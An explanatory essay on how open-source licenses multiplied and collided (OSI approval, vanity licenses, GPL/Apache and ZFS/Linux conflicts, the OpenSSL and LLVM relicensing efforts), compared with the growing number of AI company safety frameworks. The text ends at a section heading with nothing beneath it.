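# What open-source license proliferation teaches about the fragmentation of AI safety frameworks

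## What are open-source licenses and AI safety frameworks?

An open-source license is a standing copyright permission that lets anyone use, change and share software on stated conditions. An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Private parties write both for their own purposes, and both have multiplied. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source licenses, began with a handful in the late 1990s and had approved about 60 by the mid-2000s, according to its *The License Proliferation Project* (2006). One AI company had a safety framework in September 2023. Two years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve in *International AI Safety Report*.

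Programmers use the term "license proliferation" for the growth in the number of licenses and the problems of choosing, combining and reading them. They have had more than twenty years to learn what harm it does and how to respond. AI companies and their regulators are at a much earlier stage of what may or may not be the same process.

### Why software needs a license

In the United States, copyright covers the expression in a computer program but not the ideas, algorithms or methods behind it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs*. By default, only the owner may reproduce the work, distribute it or prepare new works based on it, but the owner may license others to do so on specific terms, according to the Office's *Circular 1a*.

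A programmer who posts code online without stating license terms has therefore not given it away. *No License*, a Choose License guide for developers, warns that anyone else who copies, changes or distributes the code risks a lawsuit. Each contributor holds the copyright in their own code, so once a project has several contributors, none of them, including the original author, can freely use the whole without the others' permission. For the same reason, relicensing, or moving existing work to another license, normally needs the consent of every copyright holder.

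Copyright bans people from copying or distributing code without permission, and an open-source license gives everyone that permission in advance, subject to conditions. The ban also makes the license enforceable, because someone who breaks the conditions has no other right to the code. A German court reasoned this way in a 2004 case over the networking software netfilter/iptables. It held that the distributor had no right to distribute the program if it had not agreed to the license.

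### The Open Source Definition and OSI approval

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the accepted test of whether a license counts as open source. Its founders adapted this test, the Open Source Definition, from the guidelines of Debian, a community of developers that distributes free software. OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the test's ten criteria and explains the reasons for them. A license must let anyone redistribute the software, including for money. It must guarantee access to the source code, the form in which programmers edit a program, and allow modified versions. It may not discriminate against any person, group, or field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. Most of the remaining criteria block indirect ways of removing these freedoms, such as tying the rights to one product or requiring a non-disclosure agreement.

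None of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition addresses whether a developer may combine code under one approved license with code under another. A license can therefore meet all ten and still be useless to a developer who wants to combine code this way.

Anyone, including a license's author, can submit its text for approval on a public mailing list, where anybody may comment. A committee looks for consensus, normally after 60 days, and the board votes on the committee's recommendation. The current rules, in the Open Source Initiative's *The License Review process* (2006), require a new license to meet the Definition, to be usable by any licensor without changes to its terms, and to fill a gap that existing licenses leave.

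The OSI's approval has no legal force, but Vaughan-Nichols (2005) observed in *Open-Source Referees Change the Rules* that hardly anyone would adopt a license described as open source if the OSI had not approved it. The OSI can withhold the name "open source" from a bad license, but it cannot stop anyone from writing one or make anyone give up a license it has already approved.

### Permissive and copyleft licenses

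Open-source licenses differ most in what they require of people who change the code. Copyleft licenses require modified versions to be shared under the same terms, while permissive licenses do not.

The MIT License is a short permissive license. SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a catalogue of standard licenses, gives the full text in three paragraphs. Anyone may use, change and sell the software, as long as the copyright notice and the permission stay with all substantial copies. The author accepts no liability. If a company improves MIT-licensed code for reading image files and sells it inside a closed product, it has to include the notice but can keep its improvements secret.

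Now suppose that the same code is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license. If the company sells its improved version, it must license that version under the GPL too, its own additions included, and make the source code available. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, by the group behind the GPL, gives the reason: without such a rule a middleman could turn free software into a proprietary product and strip away the freedom that the author gave. The duty has limits. As the Open Source Initiative explains in its answers to common questions, under most copyleft licenses it begins only when someone distributes a copy, and it does not reach separate programs that merely ship alongside. (The OSI also dislikes "permissive" as the opposite of copyleft, because it regards all open-source licenses as permissive. The usage is common all the same.)

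Two licenses are compatible if a developer can combine code under each and distribute the result while meeting the conditions of both. Permissive licenses seldom prevent this, but two different copyleft licenses may each require the combined program to carry only its own terms.

### Safety frameworks, model licenses and voluntary commitments

Three kinds of AI document can be compared to software licenses, and the most elaborate is the safety framework. Its core is a promise that the company will apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, calls this an if-then commitment.

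To write such a promise, a company starts with a threat model, a plausible way an AI system could lead to catastrophic harm. METR, a research group that helped originate the idea of these policies, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. It runs evaluations to test whether a model has come near the threshold, and names the safeguards that apply if it has.

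Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how these parts fit together. A model crosses one of its thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. One way to test for this is an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do with the model than without it. METR notes that Anthropic used such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. They also include protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

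A missing copyright notice is easy to check for, but even the company that built a model can be unsure whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It said it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing the tests did not show the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

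A model license is the set of terms under which a developer releases a model's weights. Like a software license, it specifies what strangers may do with something they have downloaded. Some model licenses contain a behavioral-use clause, which forbids named uses of the model and which users must pass on to later users. The OSI's Open Source Definition rules out such clauses because they discriminate against fields of endeavor. Asked whether an author can stop "evil people" from using a program, the OSI replies that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." A model whose license has a behavioral-use clause is therefore not open source in the OSI's sense, even if anyone can download it. Such a clause is also hard to enforce. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can use and modify downloaded models without any oversight by the original developer. The developer may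 have a right to sue but no way to learn that anyone has broken the terms.

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by companies, usually made at a government's invitation, that no law enforces. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Four more have joined since, according to METR. Such a pledge commits each company to writing a framework but leaves most of the wording to the company.

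| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source license | Anyone, though most authors reuse an existing text | Everyone who copies, changes or distributes the code | The copyright holders, in court |
| Model license | The developer that releases the weights | Everyone who takes the weights on those terms | The developer, in court |
| Safety framework | The company that builds the models | That same company | The company itself, and a government where a law requires compliance |
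| Voluntary commitment | Companies and the governments that invite them | The companies that sign | Nobody, apart from public criticism |

The third row is the odd one. A license's author sets terms for other people and can sue them for breaking those terms, while a company with a safety framework sets terms for itself and usually also judges whether it has kept them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's 2026 revision from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the new reports that the policy requires but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

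The company can also change its terms. An open-source author can do so only for new versions, because recipients have a perpetual right to build on the code they have already received. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written soon after the first version, described a commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if its rivals don't. There are arguments for that change, but nobody outside the company had a contract or copyright they could use to oppose it.

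Legislation has begun to change this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which lets the state hold a company to a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic has responded by keeping its older policy voluntary and meeting its legal duties through separate documents. One company can therefore have two frameworks, and Anthropic's do not share a definition of catastrophic risk.

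### Timeline

Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser. The OSI had its first formal list of approved licenses by October 1999, according to Open Source Initiative (2006). In those years it encouraged companies that found no existing license suitable to submit a new one, and many did. By 2004 the OSI was campaigning to slow the growth in the number of licenses.

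The complaint was public by February 2005, when Martin Fink, a Linux executive at Hewlett-Packard, criticised the Open Source Initiative (OSI) at the LinuxWorld trade show in Boston for approving licenses merely because they complied with a specification. eWeek's *OSI Should Close Open-Source Licenses* (2005) counted more than 50 licenses and proposed eliminating most of them. In April the OSI's board agreed that proliferation had become "a significant barrier to open-source deployment", and in 2006 it accepted a committee's report on the problem. The list did not shrink, and the OSI's *OSI Approved Licenses* now has about 120 entries, although this overstates the number of distinct licenses because each version is counted separately.

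AI companies have moved faster. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its policy into effect on September 19, 2023, and GovAI describes Anthropic as the first company to publish such a policy. The Seoul commitments followed eight months later, and in 2025 the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled. California's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Legal requirements therefore arrived when there were only about a dozen frameworks. The OSI had to deal with several times as many licenses and could rely only on persuasion.

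### The question

Whether a large number of documents is a problem depends on what people need to do with them. In March 2005, a member of an OSI mailing list paraphrased a speech in which Mårten Mickos, then head of the database company MySQL, called it a success that a thousand open-source packages have 50 licenses while a thousand commercial packages have a thousand. Fink (2005), in *An explanation of the difficulty of solving licenseproliferation in one sentence*, put the number of open-source licenses at 58 and rejected the comparison, arguing that commercial vendors license finished programs, whereas open source is about sharing source code.

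Fink's objection does not obviously apply to safety frameworks, because nobody has to merge two companies' frameworks into one. But regulators, auditors and the public do have to compare them, and to judge whether two companies mean the same thing when they both report that a model is below the threshold.

Two remedies come up repeatedly: convergence and modular composition. Convergence means that separate documents move toward the same definitions, thresholds and duties. It can happen through law or through imitation, as when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that Anthropic considers broadly similar to its own. Modular composition means building each document from standard, separately defined parts, so that documents differ only in which parts they use. Computer Associates was already calling for a modular open-source license in April 2005, according to eWeek's *Open Season on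 Open-Source Licenses* (2005).

The first question is how far the experience of open-source licensing, including its problems and the partly successful attempts to fix them, applies to AI. The second is whether one common standard or separate frameworks built from shared parts would work better for overseeing AI companies.

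## Why did open-source licenses multiply?

Most new open-source licenses were slightly modified versions of older ones. By early 2005 the OSI had approved 58, and Martin Fink of Hewlett-Packard thought most were variants of four or five, according to CRN's *GPL 3 Eyed As Way To Slow Proliferation Of Open-Source Licenses*. Some license authors had a legal or commercial problem that no existing license solved, but many did not.

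### Company names and company terms

Some organisations wrote what programmers call vanity licenses, which serve one organisation, often name it, and add little to existing licenses. Computer Associates wrote the Computer Associates Trusted Open Source License when it released the code of its Ingres r3 database, and soon regretted it. *Open-source board eyes fewer licenses* (CNET News, 2005) quotes Tony Gaughan, a senior vice president at the company: "If we had taken more counsel, we might have done things differently." Intel had a lightly changed version of the BSD license, a permissive license from the University of California, Berkeley. *OSI Tackles License ‘Explosion’* (Wagner, 2005) reports that few developers outside Intel adopted this version in five years, and that Intel asked the OSI to remove it from its list of approved licenses.

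Fink's example was the Common Development and Distribution License (CDDL), a slight modification of the Mozilla Public License (MPL) that Sun Microsystems introduced for its Solaris operating system. Fink said companies like Sun made such changes to put their own name on a license. Sun was a rival of Hewlett-Packard, and the example is not very good. The CDDL's title does not mention Sun, and an OSI committee later listed it among the popular licenses.

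Individuals wrote vanity licenses too. Lyman's *License issues lining up for Linux, open source* reports that Larry Rosen, a lawyer who had handled applications for the OSI, read some of them out at an industry summit. One applicant hoped for approval of "my own beloved license". Another admitted not having read all the existing licenses but guessed that none would do.

Wheeler (2008), in *FLOSS License Proliferation*, blamed the spread of licenses on inexperience. Programmers who know little about copyright ask their organisation's lawyers for a license, and the lawyers often don't know that standard ones exist. Wheeler had tried to get CVC3, a program that proves logical formulas, into the Fedora version of Linux. Its license was the BSD license with added clauses, and Fedora's legal team was unenthusiastic about it. Wheeler, who is not a lawyer, read one of the added clauses as making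 anyone who passed on a copy pay the developers' legal costs, even if the developers had broken the law.

### Gaps in older licenses

Other people wrote new licenses to fix a defect in an existing one. A copyright license lets people copy a program, but the program's author may also hold a patent on a method it uses and could sue them for infringing it. Version 2 of the GPL (1991) does not clearly grant patent rights, though many people think it does so by implication. Sfekas and Gomulkiewicz (2007), in *For Approval*, agreed but wanted to remove the doubt, so their Simple Public License grants any rights the author has in the software except trademarks.

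Jurisdiction was another gap. One application Rosen read out proposed a license based on Australian law, and he treated jurisdiction as a legitimate issue that the open-source community had yet to address. A blogger at the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) who considers proliferation bad still accepted patents, trademarks and changes in regulation as possible reasons for a new license.

A new version of an old license can also close such gaps, but only if the license's steward publishes one. The GPL's steward, the Free Software Foundation, published no new version between 1991 and 2007. During that time, anyone who wanted an explicit patent grant had to find another license or write one.

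### Institutions and business models

A few institutions could not easily use the ordinary licenses. Work that US government employees produce in their jobs generally has no copyright protection in the United States, so a license that relies on copyright suits it poorly. NASA's license deals with this and with the government's concerns about warranties, indemnities and which law applies. The Educational Community License is for educational establishments only.

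Many more of the new licenses came from companies trying to make money. The GPL would make these companies share their own additions, while a permissive license would let competitors keep their additions secret. The MPL is a compromise that applies copyleft file by file, so a company must share its changes to the existing files but can keep its own separate files closed. Analyst Gordon Haff told CRN that the GPL's unfriendliness to commerce had directly caused the proliferation.

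In April 2005 the OSI's board called corporate licenses of the Mozilla type "a worthy experiment that has failed", partly because Mozilla itself had moved toward the GPL. West (2005), in *OSI's war on corporate licenses*, replied that Mozilla had changed from a company's project into an independent one, and that Eclipse, a set of programming tools, was attracting developers and revenue under a license of the same type. West had the stronger argument, since four of the nine licenses that the OSI's own committee listed as popular a year later were of this type: the MPL, the CDDL, the Common Public License and the Eclipse Public License.

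Some companies wanted credit for their software. SugarCRM, which makes customer-management software, adapted the MPL into the Sugar Public License. *The Curse of Open Source License Proliferation* (Hinkle, 2008) reports that the OSI rejected it but accepted the similar Common Public Attribution License from another company, Socialtext. Hinkle attributed both licenses to branding. SugarCRM later switched to version 3 of the GPL.

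### Approval without a test of need

The OSI's early policy made it easy for licenses to multiply. Webster (2005), in *OSI*, quoted the board's explanation that in 1998, when the OSI was still building credibility with programmers and companies, the best policy seemed "a completely non-directive one". The OSI checked licenses against the Open Source Definition and let the market determine which would survive.

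Fink attacked this in a February 2005 speech. He wanted the OSI to judge a license by its "ability to further innovate the business model of the open source industry". His complaint was mostly right but overstated. The OSI had received hundreds of licenses and approved only about 60, and its board sometimes considered need. *An explanation of the difficulty of solving license proliferation in one sentence* (Nelson, 2005) quotes the minutes of an earlier meeting about the Wonka Public License. The board found that the license was open source but differed too little from existing ones, and asked its author to use the BSD license instead. If the author refused, the board would reconsider approving it. The board discouraged duplicates but had no rule that let it refuse one permanently.

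Some developers thought the OSI should have no such rule. In an exchange with Fink, the developer Evan Prodromou argued that software meeting the Definition is open source, and that the OSI's job was to certify it. This is a reasonable view of a certifier's role, but it leaves nobody to judge whether a license is worth having. Mitchell (2019), a lawyer, criticized the approval process in *Don't Rely on OSI Approval*, warning that for almost any practical need, the approved list includes licenses a user would not want and omits many they would.

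### Who gains and who pays

Whoever writes a tailored license gets the terms they want and drafts them only once. Everyone who later uses the code has to read those terms, and anyone who combines it with other code has to check whether the two licenses are compatible. In the mailing-list debate of March 2005, Forrest Cavalier maintained that licenses exist to serve software authors. Taylor (2005), in *An explanation of the difficulty of solving license proliferation in one sentence*, answered that users have needs too, because they may want to combine two programs and release the result.

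The same disagreement lay behind Mårten Mickos's reported praise for the low ratio of licenses to packages. Fink replied that open source is about sharing source code. If so, that ratio is the wrong measure, because the number of license pairs is what matters to someone combining code. Fink told CRN that 60 licenses made "a matrix of hell". Even 58 licenses form 1,653 possible pairs, and a 59th adds 58 more, none of which its author has to check.

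Rosen suggested, however, that nobody would mind the number of licenses if they were all compatible. Having fewer licenses would not necessarily have made them more compatible. Nelson, then the OSI's president, told CNET News that if the OSI had refused Sun's license, Sun would probably have used the MPL. Like Sun's license, the MPL was incompatible with the GPL.

It is less clear that authors gained. Wheeler thought that other developers would avoid a program with a non-standard license and that it would fall into oblivion. Intel's experience fits this. But a project chooses its license at the start, when its leaders usually know least, and by the time they discover a mistake, they may need every contributor's consent to fix it. The lawyer who drafted the license has been paid either way, and Eric Raymond, a founder of the OSI, told Wagner that lawyers were the only people who really benefited.

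Many license authors misjudged their own interests and ignored other people's. Companies that complained about proliferation had often contributed to it. Michael Olson, the head of the database company Sleepycat, told CNET News that the situation was "confusing as hell to explain to customers", but Sleepycat had its own license. Computer Associates and IBM, which had two, were prominent in the Open Source Development Labs, the industry group pressing the OSI to act. Nelson responded that the group should start with its own members (quoted in Fink, 2005, *Should the three new criteria be in the OSD?*). Fink replied there that he approved about three open-source projects a week at Hewlett-Packard and had never needed to create a license.

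### The 2006 count

The best evidence on how much each cause mattered comes from the Open Source Initiative's *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006), which sorted 58 licenses into seven groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, widely used or with strong communities | 9 | GPL, MIT License, CDDL |
| Special purpose | 3 | NASA's license, Educational Community License |
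| Redundant with more popular licenses | 9 | Fair License, Lucent Public License 1.02 |
| Non-reusable | 24 | IBM Public License, Sleepycat License, PHP License |
| Other | 5 | Artistic License, Open Software License |
| Superseded by a newer version | 4 | MPL 1.0, Apache Software License 1.1 |
| Voluntarily retired | 4 | Intel Open Source License |

The OSI had approved 24 non-reusable licenses, which are specific to their authors, so nobody else can adopt them. They make up almost half of the list, excluding the eight superseded and retired licenses.

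Licenses also multiplied because some of them could not be reused. A company that liked the terms of the IBM Public License could not use them for its own code, so it had to write a new license. IBM's second license, the Common Public License, avoided this problem, and the committee put it in the popular group.

The committee said that many, but not all, of the 24 were vanity licenses. The group includes the licenses of the widely used programming languages PHP and Python, so a license could be useless to other authors and still cover important software. The count therefore measures how often authors wrote licenses only for themselves, whether or not they had a good reason.

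Special institutional needs explain only three licenses, and outright duplication explains perhaps nine, five of which the committee considered redundant with the BSD license. The classification was partly a policy choice. The committee admitted that several of the licenses it classed as redundant were excellent and had their own followings, and said it had put them in that group because it had to prune somewhere.

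### The case for some diversity

In *Open Source License Proliferation* (2009), Robert Gomulkiewicz, a law professor who co-wrote the Simple Public License, considered whether the growing number of licenses was hopeless confusion or helpful diversity. According to Gallagher Law Library's *Faculty Publication on Open Source Software Licenses* (2009), he drew on his experience of submitting that license to the OSI to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of having many licenses, then proposed three steps to reduce the problems.

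His license is a useful test case because it was neither a vanity license nor a new set of terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Simple Public License* (2007) reproduces the text, which describes itself as a plain-language implementation of version 2 of the GPL. The wording differs from the GPL's, but the goal is the same. A programmer without a lawyer may well be better off with a license they can read, and the OSI had said in 2005 that licenses should be understandable to non-lawyers.

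Rewording the GPL as a new license creates its own uncertainty. The new text is meant to be interpreted consistently with the GPL, but that helps only where the two agree, and the new license was deliberately more explicit about patents. The OSI approved it in June 2007, two years after adopting a rule against duplicative licenses, which suggests that it is hard to say what counts as a duplicate.

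A new license is easier to justify when it offers terms that no existing license does. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk defended the MPL, the CDDL and the Eclipse license on these grounds in 2008. He conceded that they might create "islands of code", but said some of the islands were very large, which indicated that the licenses met a need. Diane Peters, a member of the committee, told eWeek that it had dropped a plan to recommend some licenses over others partly because different business models had different needs.

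### Source-available and ethical licenses

People kept writing licenses outside the OSI's process. Mitchell (2023) noted that the Blue Oak list, which covers only permissive licenses, had more than 180 entries, at least a hundred of which the OSI had never approved.

Some later licenses departed from the Open Source Definition. These source-available licenses let people read the code, and usually change it, but restrict certain uses, most often commercial ones. The Commons Clause of 2018 is a paragraph that developers add to an existing license to withhold the right to sell the software. The same year, the database company MongoDB published the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who offers the software as an online service to release the code they use to run that service. Both were responses to companies renting out other people's programs over the internet, which few companies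 did in 1998.

An ethical license forbids uses that its author considers wrong, much as the behavioral-use clause in an AI model license does. The Hippocratic License of 2019, for example, prohibits uses that violate human rights. Developers put such rules in copyright licenses because a license is "a statement of values, in legally executable form", according to *How Licenses Learn* (Choksi and Grimmelmann, 2024). The paper argues that communities design new licenses when existing ones don't match their needs or when members disagree about the rules.

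In 2021 Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who was helping to write a license of this kind for the machine-learning library ml5.js, argued that the campaign against proliferation had a hidden drawback. A fairly small and uniform group had led the early movement. When its members agreed to avoid new licenses, they made permanent the concerns they had already written into approved licenses, such as access to modified code, and largely stopped considering others, such as unethical use. The movement has since grown and become more varied, and Weinberg thought it should start experimenting again. He accepted that standardization had benefited the community and that new licenses would make lawyers anxious.

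Unethical use is a weak example for this argument. The Open Source Definition prohibited discrimination against fields of endeavor years before the OSI tried to limit the number of licenses, so ethical licenses would have failed that test no matter how many other licenses the OSI approved. Weinberg partly anticipates this objection. He says the community did debate some of these concerns, but that its conclusions need not bind a different community today.

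He is more persuasive about problems the founders had not considered, such as who controls a user's data when the software runs on someone else's computer. The Cryptographic Autonomy License addressed this by requiring operators to give users access to their own data. Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the OSI, resigned in January 2020 because he believed the organization had already decided to accept that license. According to Slashdot, he thought three licenses were enough. The OSI approved the Cryptographic Autonomy License in February 2020.

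## What did incompatible licenses cost?

People who complained about license proliferation meant three different things, according to the Open Source Initiative's 2006 committee report. Individuals and small companies mostly said that there were too many licenses to choose from. Larger companies said that some licenses were incompatible, so developers could not combine code released under them, and that when a product contained code under many licenses, those licenses took a long time to read and understand.

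This division is unsurprising, because someone starting a project picks a license once, while a company selling a product that contains hundreds of other people's components has to check the license of each. *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), by the software-auditing company Black Duck, found an average of 1,180 open-source components per application. About 11% of components had a custom or modified license, which needs individual legal review. That would be about 130 components per application, though some may share a license text. Reviewers also can't rely on the license a project declares. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026), by Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, reports that Wolter and colleagues found that in about half of the GitHub projects they analyzed, the declared license did not reflect all the licenses inside.

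If two licenses are incompatible, a company may have to leave code out, rewrite it, or persuade the code's owners to change the license. Paying lawyers to read the licenses more carefully doesn't make them compatible.

### How two licenses conflict

Two licenses conflict when nobody can obey both. *LiResolver* (2023), which describes a tool for fixing such conflicts, gives the example of one license that requires users to contact the author and another that forbids it. Real conflicts are usually less obvious. Many arise because one license forbids added restrictions and the other contains a term that counts as one.

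Suppose a developer wants to include a library licensed under the permissive Apache License 2.0 in a program licensed under version 2 of the GPL.

1. The GPL requires the developer to distribute the combined program as a whole under the GPL, and to impose no further restrictions on the people who receive it.
2. The Apache License grants recipients a patent license, but ends it for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent.
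3. Version 2 of the GPL has no such condition, so the Free Software Foundation regards the condition as a further restriction.
4. If the developer keeps the condition, they break the GPL. They cannot drop it either, because the patent rights belong to the library's contributors, who granted them only on that condition.

On this reading, the developer can combine the two and use the result privately, but cannot distribute it.

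Both terms are deliberate. The GPL's ban protects users' freedom, and the Apache term discourages patent lawsuits, which is partly why companies prefer that license, according to RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026). Both licenses are also very popular. Wheeler wanted developers to keep to a handful of standard licenses, but his list included version 2 of the GPL and possibly Apache 2.0, which he noted were incompatible.

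Developers can use Apache-licensed code in software under version 3 of the GPL, but they cannot combine version 3 code with code licensed under "version 2 only," although the same organization wrote both licenses. The two conflict because version 3 requires some distributors to supply the information needed to install modified software on a device, and version 2 does not.

These conflicts affected ordinary projects. Bootstrap, a toolkit for building web pages, moved from Apache 2.0 to the MIT License because some of its users still needed compatibility with version 2 of the GPL. The conflict affected publishing systems including WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, although Joomla had bundled Bootstrap anyway.

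### ZFS and Linux

The best-known conflict is between the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ZFS, a file system that Sun Microsystems developed for Solaris. The kernel is licensed only under version 2 of the GPL. ZFS is licensed under the CDDL, which applies copyleft file by file. People can combine ZFS files with files under other licenses, and even distribute the compiled program under another license, as long as the source code of the ZFS files remains available under the CDDL.

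The GPL's copyleft covers the whole work, so if Linux with ZFS is a single work derived from the kernel, the ZFS files must also be under the GPL. The CDDL requires those files to stay under the CDDL. A distributor cannot meet both requirements, and only the copyright holders can put ZFS under a different license.

There is a dispute over whether distributing ZFS with Linux violates their licenses. In 2015 the developers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, announced that it would include ZFS, and in 2016 they said a legal review had found this safe. Ubuntu supplies ZFS as a module, a separate compiled file that the kernel loads when needed. Bradley Kuhn and Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL, replied that the compiled module is a derivative work of the kernel and that distributing it violates both licenses.

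Ubuntu also had defenders. Eben Moglen, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL, argued that the combination might break the letter of the GPL but respected the spirit of both licenses, and that a court would care about the spirit. James Bottomley, a kernel developer, thought nobody could construct "a convincing theory of harm", since all the source code is available. These are good reasons to think that Ubuntu would not lose a lawsuit, but they don't show that the licenses permit the combination, and a cautious distributor may want that assurance.

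Most Linux distributions, including Debian, leave ZFS out, while FreeBSD, an operating system with a permissive license, includes it. Removing vanity licenses would not have prevented any of this, because the CDDL and version 2 of the GPL were both on the OSI committee's popular list.

### What it takes to change a license

A project can escape a conflict by relicensing if every copyright holder consents. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, is a well-documented case. Its license, which dated from the 1990s, required any advertisement that mentioned the software's features to acknowledge the OpenSSL Project. The project announced in 2015 that it would change to Apache 2.0, and in March 2017 it set out to contact nearly 400 people, who had made more than 31,000 changes to the code.

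A year later, the project was still looking for the last couple of dozen contributors, according to OpenSSL's *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018). Meeker (2018) reported in *OpenSSL Moves to Apache 2.0 Software License* that the effort was complete in December 2018. The first release under the new license came in September 2021, according to a Debian mailing list notice, *OpenSSL relicensed to Apache 2.0* (2021). OpenSSL therefore took over three years to settle the permissions and about six to release software under the new terms.

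Contributors also disagreed about what counted as consent. In a message quoted in *License change agreement* (Meissner, 2017), Otto Moerbeek insisted that every author had to agree explicitly, and that neither a majority vote nor silence was enough. Other projects have reportedly been less strict. According to one account, Mozilla relied on permission from the owners of 95% of its code and the absence of objections from the rest when it relicensed.

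OpenSSL's license change did not solve the problem that some users cared about most. Gibson-Mount (2017), in *License change agreement*, complained that the new license, like the old one, conflicted with version 2 of the GPL, and that people had raised this as soon as the discussion began in 2015.

Relicensing a larger project means finding more people. The developers of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, wanted a single license partly because the existing ones made it hard to move code between parts of the project, according to the technology site Packt Hub. The LLVM Project's *2021 LLVM Relicensing November2021 Update* (2021) counted about 2,800 contributors' email addresses, 220 corporations that might own some of the code, and 32 million lines to relicense. The project's *August 2022 LLVM relicensing update & further suggestions for help* (2022) reported that only 2%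 of those lines still had to be relicensed, but that agreements were still missing from 421 individuals and 122 companies or universities.

In the meantime LLVM asked contributors to offer new code under both the old and the new license. *Relicensing next step*, a later proposal to end this rule, explained that the project was missing out on outside code available only under the new license, such as Microsoft's C++ standard library. One project's licensing problems can also affect projects built on it. Wheeler gave the example of Squeak, a programming system that had spent years trying to correct early licensing mistakes. The delay made it harder to distribute Scratch, which was built on Squeak.

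### How common are conflicts?

Published rates of license conflict differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports results from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and from LiDetector, a machine-learning tool that detects incompatible licenses. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues, who built a similar tool called DIKE, and add their own study of code that developers copied between projects. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) used language models to rank licenses by permissiveness, then compared packages with their dependencies, the other packages they need to run.

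| Sample | What counts as a problem | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package releases on PyPI | Incompatible licenses among a release and its dependencies | 7% of releases | *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* |
| Over 16,000 popular projects | License conflicts found by DIKE | Over 25% of projects | Jahanshahi and colleagues |
| 1,846 projects | Incompatibilities found by LiDetector | Over 72% of projects | *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* |
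| 9.3 million packages in five ecosystems | A package with a more permissive license than its dependency | 12.3% to 57.4%, depending on the ecosystem | Oderinwale and colleagues |
| 212 million pairs of projects sharing at least ten copied files | A high-risk combination, including missing licenses | 39% of pairs | Jahanshahi and colleagues |
| 947 commercial codebases | Licenses that conflict with each other or with the intended distribution | 68% of codebases | Black Duck |

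Estimates of license incompatibility on PyPI depend heavily on the definition. One study found incompatibilities in 7% of releases, while Oderinwale and colleagues found that only about 54% of license relationships were consistent. But they count a relationship as inconsistent whenever a package has a more permissive license than its dependency, which they acknowledge isn't necessarily a violation. In three of the five ecosystems they studied, including npm, the JavaScript registry, the most common such pair is an MIT package that depends on an Apache one. This is normally legal because the dependency keeps its own license, so their figures are not a good estimate of how often developers violate licenses.

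The 7% figure is closer to what the OSI's committee meant. In 61% of those cases, the conflict came from a transitive dependency, a package the developer got only because another package needed it. Many developers may never have seen the license that caused the conflict.

Checking declared dependencies can miss copied code. In a sample of 57,341 high-risk pairs of projects, Jahanshahi and colleagues found a declared dependency in only 2.43%. But their 39% figure is weak evidence about proliferation, because in 35 million of the 82 million pairs it covers, neither project had a license. They also grouped licenses by type and treated copying from a permissive project into a copyleft one as safe, so their method could not detect the conflict between Apache 2.0 and version 2 of the GPL.

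Black Duck's audit, published in March 2026, covers code that companies submitted between November 2024 and October 2025. The share of codebases with license conflicts rose from 56% to 68% in a year, the largest increase the company has recorded. The average codebase had 104 conflicts but the median had eight, so a few codebases with very many conflicts raised the average. Black Duck sells these audits, often to companies that are buying other companies, and its sample is not random. *Black Duck Report is Meaningless Without Source Code* (Williamson, 2009) criticized the company for publishing license statistics that outsiders could not check.

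The audit also counts a GPL component in a closed commercial product as a conflict, which would be a problem even if the GPL were the only open-source license. When Black Duck left out conflicts between components, 59% of codebases still had at least one conflict. The other nine percentage points of the headline figure are codebases whose only conflicts were between components. More codebases may have had both kinds, but the headline figure still overstates the harm from having many licenses.

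### Conflicts that reached a court

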